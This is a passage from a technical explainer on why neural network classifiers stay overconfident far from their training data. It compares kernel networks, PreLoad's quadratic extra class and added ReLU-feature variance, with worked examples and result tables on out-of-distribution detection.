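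The kernel network in the first row uses the same encoder as its parent. Its average confidence was about 0.97 on CIFAR-10 photographs but 0.11 on house numbers, so the encoder must have given most house numbers features unlike those of the ten classes. The parent's mistakenly high confidence on house numbers therefore arose in the layers after the encoder, which treated these unusual features as strong evidence for a class.

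### How the constant changes with sample size

The constant $b/\log n$ shrinks as the training set grows. Confidence still returns to the class frequencies for any finite training set, but the input may have to be farther away.

As a simplified example of the size of the effect, suppose two classes are equally common and the nearest region contains only one of them. Let $b = 1$, and let the region's Gaussian have a height of 1 and a fixed width. The Gaussian falls to the constant at a distance of $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$ widths from its center, which is 1.97 widths for 1,000 examples and 2.29 for 1,000,000.

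| Distance from the centre, in widths | Confidence, 1,000 examples | Confidence, 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.501 | 0.501 |

In this illustration, more data makes the network only slightly more confident at a given distance. The training set would need about $10^{39}$ examples for the Gaussian to match the constant at three widths.

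In a real kernel network, the trend could be the opposite. A larger training set usually populates more regions, so each Gaussian can be narrower. If the width fell by more than 14% between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples, the confident area would shrink. Each Gaussian's share of its class, $n_{ry}/n_y$, also tends to fall as the examples spread over more regions. Dey and colleagues found that large networks trained on 10,000 examples had about as many populated regions as examples.

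The choice of $b$ also matters. Dey and colleagues set it to almost exactly 1 for tabular data, but the height of a Gaussian depends on its width and the number of features. Doubling the width of a ten-dimensional Gaussian lowers its peak by a factor of 1,024, so the same constant can be negligible on one dataset and dominate on another.

Before publishing the method in 2025, Dey and colleagues used a constant that shrank much faster, in proportion to $1/n$ times the lowest density at any training example. In the simplified calculation, a constant of $1/n$ would equal the Gaussian's value 3.72 widths from its center with 1,000 training examples and 5.26 widths from it with 1,000,000.

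### An extra class that wins far away

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* keeps the ordinary logits and adds a class for unfamiliar inputs. The method is called PreLoad. If $G(x)$ is the vector of features entering the last layer, the logit of an ordinary class $c$ is $w_c^\top G(x) + b_c$. The extra class uses the squares of the features, with weights $u_j$ that must be positive:

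$$z_{\text{extra}}(x) = \sum_j u_j\,G_j(x)^2 + b_{\text{extra}}$$

Far out along a ray, the ordinary logits of a ReLU network grow at most linearly with distance, while the extra logit usually grows quadratically. Therefore, under a condition similar to the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, the extra class has the highest probability far enough along almost every ray. The paper also proves that, for any type of network, no ordinary class's probability can tend to 1.

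This guarantee doesn't specify a distance either. Suppose a network has a single feature $g$, and the logits are $2g$ for cat, 0 for dog and $0.1g^2 - 5$ for the extra class. At $g = 20$, the network still gives "cat" a probability of 0.993. The extra class becomes more probable than cat only at about $g = 22$. If a larger training set raised the cat weight from 2 to 4, this point would move to about $g = 41$, unless the extra class's weight grew too.

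The theorem requires no outlier data, but the researchers used 300,000 outside images to train the extra class. They also trained a network on the same images with an ordinary extra class, whose logit is linear in the features, so comparing the two networks isolates the effect of squaring. The far-away inputs were images of uniform noise multiplied by 10,000.

| Training data | Measure | Ordinary network | Linear extra class | PreLoad |
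|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | FPR@95, far-away noise | 99.4% | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | FPR@95, six other OOD sets | 23.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| House numbers | accuracy | 97.4% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR@95, far-away noise | 100.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR@95, six other OOD sets | 51.1% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 94.9% | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR@95, far-away noise | 100.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
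| CIFAR-100 | FPR@95, six other OOD sets | 77.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | accuracy | 77.3% | 73.6% | 71.9% |

Only PreLoad rejected the far-away noise every time. The error bars suggest that the linear extra class either worked or failed completely in each of the five training runs per dataset, and that it failed in four runs on house numbers and in one run on each CIFAR dataset. This fits Vernekar and colleagues' warning that an ordinary reject class is not guaranteed to have the fastest-growing logit.

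The two extra classes performed about equally well on the six other sets, which contain valid images. Since squaring made little difference there, the improvement must come mainly from the outlier images. Neither method helped the CIFAR-100 network detect CIFAR-10 photographs. FPR@95 was 79.2% for the ordinary network, 79.4% for the linear extra class and 80.5% for PreLoad.

PreLoad lowered accuracy most on CIFAR-100, by 5.4 percentage points. Adding the extra class to an already trained network and then fine-tuning the network reduced this drop to 0.5 points, but raised the average FPR@95 on the six sets from 25.9% to 39.5%.

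### Infinitely many ReLU features

A Bayesian ReLU network's confidence can stay high far from the data because the mean and standard deviation of its logits grow at the same rate. Kristiadi and colleagues extend the network by adding uncertainty that grows faster than the mean.

To see where this uncertainty comes from, take a single input $x > 0$ and a sum of ReLU units with random weights, $\sum_i w_i \max(0, x - c_i)$. The $i$-th unit switches on at $c_i$, and the switching points are evenly spaced from zero outwards. Each active unit adds an amount proportional to $(x - c_i)^2$ to the variance. With finitely many units, all of them are on beyond the last switching point, and the variance grows only as $x^2$. With infinitely many, new units keep switching on, and the sum becomes an integral:

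$$k(x) = s^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{s^2x^3}{3}$$

The constant $s^2$ sets the scale. Mirror-image units do the same for negative inputs, and with several inputs the method averages $k$ over them. The method then adds an independent random value with this variance to each logit, which leaves the average logits unchanged.

Take a ray in an outer region, along which the mean difference between two classes' logits is $m\alpha$ at distance $\alpha$. Leaving out constant terms, the network's confidence is approximately

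$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|\,\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\left(v\alpha^2 + k\alpha^3\right)}}\right)$$

where $v\alpha^2$ is the variance from the original Bayesian network and $k\alpha^3$ is the added variance. The fraction shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so confidence approaches one half. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that with $C$ classes it approaches $1/C$ in every direction, using a linear approximation to the network and the probit approximation.

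The added variance $k$ is almost zero at the training points, so training examples can't reduce it. If its scale $s^2$ stays fixed, more data shrink $v$ but leave $k$ unchanged. In the earlier single-weight example with 99 training examples, confidence at $x = 100$ was 0.9996. Adding this variance with $s^2 = 0.01$ lowers it to 0.80, and it would still be 0.80 with unlimited data. At $x = 10{,}000$, confidence would be 0.53 with either 99 examples or unlimited data. Retuning $s^2$ for each training set could bring back some dependence on sample size.

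The researchers tested the far-away case on noise images multiplied by 2,000. For one type of Bayesian network, average confidence fell from 64.5% to 29.9% in the version trained on CIFAR-10, and from 63.4% to 27.5% in the version trained on house numbers. The theoretical limit is 10%, but each prediction averaged only ten random samples. If each sample gives nearly all its probability to a randomly chosen class, the most frequent class is chosen by 2.75 of the ten samples on average, which gives a confidence of 27.5%. The excess over 10% is therefore probably due to the small number of samples.

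For ordinary images, Kristiadi and colleagues also added the variance in the network's hidden layers, after centring and scaling the features. They tuned the scale either on familiar images alone or on familiar images and noise. The table shows average confidence.

| Training data | Test images | Ordinary network | Bayesian network | Extended, no outliers | Extended, tuned with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
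| MNIST | clothes | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MNIST | handwritten letters | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| MNIST | uniform noise | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | uniform noise | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Without outliers, the extension nearly eliminated the MNIST network's overconfidence on clothes and noise, but hardly reduced the CIFAR-10 network's overconfidence. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the Bayesian treatment already in place. This matches Pearce and colleagues' estimate that extrapolation is the larger problem only for networks trained on simple greyscale images.

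Accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points, and the main drawback was worse calibration on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose from 2.8% to 3.6% when the researchers tuned the scale on familiar images alone, and to 12.5% when they included noise. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that a single scale per layer can't give both high variance to unfamiliar images and low variance to training images close to them.

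### What the changes reveal about the cause

The clearest evidence for the theorem's mechanism is the comparison between the linear extra class and PreLoad. Both networks learned from the same outlier images, but only PreLoad, whose extra logit must outgrow the others, reliably rejected far-away noise. Kristiadi and colleagues' result also supports this mechanism, since confidence fell when they changed only how fast the variance grows.

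The kernel method's success is less specific evidence for the explanation. Dey and colleagues also applied the method to random forests, and it greatly improved the forests' OOD calibration in simulations and on 45 tabular datasets. Forests have no logits that grow with distance, so the method's success shows only that it helps to stop applying an outermost region's rule to every input beyond the data.

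None of these modifications guarantees low confidence on near-OOD images. If an encoder gives a wolf the same features as a dog, the kernel network and PreLoad must each be equally confident on both, because squaring the features or fitting Gaussians to them can't restore a difference the encoder has removed.

This limitation can be large. DDU, a method in the PreLoad comparison, fits a mixture of Gaussians to an ordinary network's features. With a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, it rejected all the far-away noise but accepted 92.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs at the usual 95% threshold. Dey and colleagues' kernel network, which also fits Gaussians to features, accepted only 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 41% for its parent. Its encoder, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, probably separates the two datasets much better than the convolutional network does.
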